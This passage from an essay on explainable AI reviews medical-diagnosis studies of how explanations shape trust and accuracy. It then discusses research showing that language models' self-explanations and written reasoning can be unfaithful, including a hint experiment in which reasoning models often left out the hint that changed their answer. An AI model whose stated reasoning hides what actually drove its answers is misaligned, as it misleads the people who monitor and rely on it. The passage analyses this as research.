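The most direct evidence on whether different receivers need different explanations comes from a study of skin disease diagnosis. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 members of the public whether moles in photographs were melanomas or harmless. They gave 153 primary care doctors the harder, open-ended task of naming the disease in a photograph. Both groups saw a trained model's prediction and confidence. Depending on the experimental condition, they saw either nothing more or also a heat map, a set of similar images, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

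The researchers arranged for the model to be right about 10 of the 12 moles that each lay person saw. On average, the model's advice raised lay people's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change in percentage points for each type of explanation.

| What lay people saw | Model right | Model wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
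| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation looks like the best of the four if we read only the last column. But its advantage depends on how often the model is right. Compared with the bare prediction, it added 4.8 points when the model was right and cost 6.5 when it was wrong. If the model is right with probability p, the net gain from the written explanation is

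4.8p − 6.5(1 − p) = 11.3p − 6.5

which is positive only when p is above about 0.58. With a model that was right half the time, people would have done better without the explanation, assuming that they trusted it just as much. This is a rough figure, because the overall differences between the four types were not statistically significant, although the extra harm from wrong written explanations was (p = 0.035).

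The written explanation mostly made lay people more inclined to agree and didn't help them tell good advice from bad. They followed it even when dermatologists had rated it as poor. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that they found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

For the doctors, by contrast, wrong advice had almost no effect on accuracy, whatever explanation came with it. With correct and incorrect advice counted together, the share of cases in which their first diagnosis was right rose by 21.5 percentage points. A prediction alone seemed to help them most, at 25.8 points, and a written explanation least, at 17.7. Zewe reports that clinicians did best without any explanation, but the gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.268).

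Xu and colleagues conclude that medical knowledge protects doctors from bad explanations. They may be right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the doctors had little accuracy to lose. Without AI, they got only 11.5% of the diagnoses right at the first attempt, whereas a lay person who judges seven moles in ten correctly could lose much more.

To compare people on the same task, the researchers also recruited 320 medical students, and more of them than of the doctors counted as "deferential". But the definition covers anyone who was right only when the model was right, so it would include a student who rejected the model's wrong suggestion and then made a different mistake. Some of the gap between students and doctors may therefore be a gap in skill.

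In an experiment with specialists, by contrast, step-by-step reasoning was the most useful kind of advice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group had no advice. The others had advice from GPT-4, which was either a brief answer, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. Those given the step-by-step argument were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without advice, and 7.2 points more often than those given the brief answer.

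Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning, which they think helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors. But asking for steps also changed GPT-4's answers. It got 80% of the cases right when it reasoned step by step, 75% with the brief answer, and 65% with the first item on the list. If the radiologists had just copied GPT-4's answers, the better answers would have accounted for five of the 7.2 points. The other 2.2 points are well within the margin of error, since the full difference could plausibly have been anything from 0.3 to 14.2 points. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have to hold the diagnosis constant and vary only the explanation, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did in their apartment experiment.

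When people see an explanation may matter as much as who they are. When doctors saw the model's suggestion and its written explanation before making their own diagnosis, the share of deferential doctors rose by 19 points. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes this as a weak point in the doctors' resistance. The result fits the apartment experiments, in which people who had committed to an estimate were better at catching mistakes. However, Xu and colleagues found no difference in final accuracy between people who saw the advice first and those who saw it second. A bank that wanted its loan officers to think for themselves could still sensibly ask for their view before showing them the score.

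### Trust without better decisions

In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians, and 88% agreed that it is important for an AI system to explain its diagnosis. When the researchers showed them false diagnoses with explanations, half trusted the diagnoses.

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) measured trust and performance separately. Ten British clinicians, nearly all of them sonographers, estimated foetal age from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's prediction, and finally with an explanation as well. The explanation matched parts of the image with parts of images from the model's training data.

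| | Alone | With prediction | With explanation as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Confidence in own estimate (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |

The prediction made a large difference to accuracy. The explanation made a small difference that could have been due to chance, as could the change in trust, which if anything fell. Only the slight rise in confidence was statistically reliable. The averages hide the fact that some clinicians improved with the explanations and others got worse. Those who called the explanations helpful afterwards tended to be the ones who had improved, but nothing the researchers knew about them beforehand, such as their age or experience, predicted who would improve. This is a problem for anyone who plans to choose an LoA by job title. With only ten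 people, though, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment on non-medical grounds for reliance. People saw a prediction and then an explanation of it. When the prediction was wrong, 33.67% of their answers were right both before and after the explanation. When the prediction was right, their accuracy fell from 64.81% before the explanation to 62.04% after it.

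Reviews of many studies seem to disagree about whether explanations help. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, 23 of 34 studies reported better diagnostic performance with explainable AI. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, from the same year, counts 13 studies, of which five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that explanations made things worse. Part of the difference may come from what the studies compare. Some of the gains in the more favourable review compare doctors who had both a prediction and an explanation with doctors who had neither. By that comparison, the average error in the ultrasound experiment fell by more than nine days, but nearly all of the fall came from the prediction. Measuring what explanations add requires comparing them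 with the same AI advice unexplained.

Explanations have a better record at raising trust, which rose in 24 of the 33 assessments in the more favourable review. But researchers mostly measure trust with questionnaires, as in 60 of the 90 studies covered by *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025). In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people who received a language model's account of a visual explanation said they understood the AI better and trusted it more, and the increase in trust seemed to come from the feeling of understanding.

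That feeling of understanding isn't a reliable sign that someone does understand. When Baer and colleagues asked participants to rate the explanations, people who gave high ratings predicted better than those who gave low ones only in the group whose explanations were completely faithful. Self-reports were therefore least informative among people who had received a bad explanation, where a regulator would most need them.

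### A language model's account of its own arithmetic

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can explain themselves in ordinary words and, within seconds, adapt the explanation for a child or an engineer. But the explanation may not be faithful, meaning that it may not describe how the model actually works. Engineers train these models largely on text that people have written, and a model can learn from it what explanations usually sound like without learning to report its own workings.

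In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traces how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at some of its outputs. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the model, made up of "features" that become active in recognisable circumstances, such as when a number ends in 6. For a given prompt, they mapped which features influenced which others. They then tested the map by suppressing or swapping features in the original model and checking whether its output changed as the map predicted.

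One prompt was 36 + 59. The researchers found two parallel pathways in the model. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This is the method children learn at school, and it doesn't match the pathways the researchers had traced.

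The schoolbook account is intelligible and gives the right answer to every sum. It would get a perfect formal accuracy score in Watson and Floridi's game as long as the model added correctly. But it is unfaithful, because it includes a carried 1 that played no part in the pathways. This would matter to an engineer who wanted to know when the model might go wrong. The schoolbook account would lead the engineer to expect errors in carrying, whereas the traced account suggests checking sums where the rough estimate is out by ten.

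Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations but had to develop its own way of doing addition during training, and nothing forced the two to match. It would be wrong to call the model's account a lie, since that implies that the model had access to the truth and hid it.

The substitute used in tracing only approximates the model, and Anthropic acknowledged that the method captured just a fraction of the computation even on short prompts. A person needed several hours to make sense of the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. An explanation from internal mechanisms can be much more faithful than the model's own account, but hardly anyone can use it, and a map of features would help a loan applicant about as little as a list of weights.

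### Hints that go unmentioned

Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this reasoning is an accurate record of how the models reached their answers. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. Where the hint led a model to switch to the suggested answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned using the hint.

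Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The reasoning that left the hint out was longer on average, so a reader couldn't have used length as a sign of candour. Training the model to get more answers right made it mention hints more often at first, but the rate soon levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

The design establishes a cause without looking inside the model. If the only change to the prompt is the hint and the answer switches to match it, the hint very probably caused the switch (the researchers adjusted for answers that changed at random). An explanation that leaves out the hint omits something important, as a bank would if it refused an applicant because of a note from her former landlord and then sent her three pages about her income.

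But the test covers only one kind of omission. It can't show that the rest of the written reasoning played no part in the answer, and a model can use a hint like this without writing anything down. Researchers at Google DeepMind argued later in 2025 that when a task is too hard for a model to do without written steps, the steps become much harder to leave out, because the model needs them to reach the answer. The two findings are compatible, because written reasoning is more likely to be faithful when the model needs it, though a reader usually can't tell whether it did.

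All the models in these 2025 experiments are now several generations old, so the 25% and the 39% can't be taken as figures for the systems people use today. But the methods are still useful. A regulator could run the hint test on any model that accepts text, including one that writes a bank's refusal letters, by adding a single fact to the file or removing one and checking whether the letter mentions that fact when the decision changes.

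*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested whether seeing a language model's reasoning helps people judge if its answers are correct. Some participants saw only the solution, and others also saw the model's reasoning or a summary of it. Participants who already knew how to solve a problem were most accurate with the solution alone, while those who had no idea how to solve it did much better when they could also see the reasoning or the summary. Explanations therefore helped the people who knew least, whereas in the skin disease experiment the lay people were the ones whom explanations misled.

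The kind of task may account for the difference. Someone who reads a worked solution can check whether each step follows, even if she couldn't have found the steps herself. A lay person who reads that a mole has an irregular border can look at the border, but she can't tell how irregular it has to be to matter.

This also means that an unfaithful explanation can still be useful. A pupil who wants to know why 36 + 59 is 95 is better off with the carried 1 than with a true account of the two pathways, because she is asking about the sum, not the model. Similarly, dermatologists rated GPT-4V's explanations of the moles by whether they fitted the image, and nobody checked whether they matched what the classifier had used. That may be good enough for a patient who can then have a biopsy. The refused loan applicant has no such independent check. She is asking what the bank's system did with her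 file, and a plausible argument that somebody like her should be refused would not answer her question, however well it was tailored to her.
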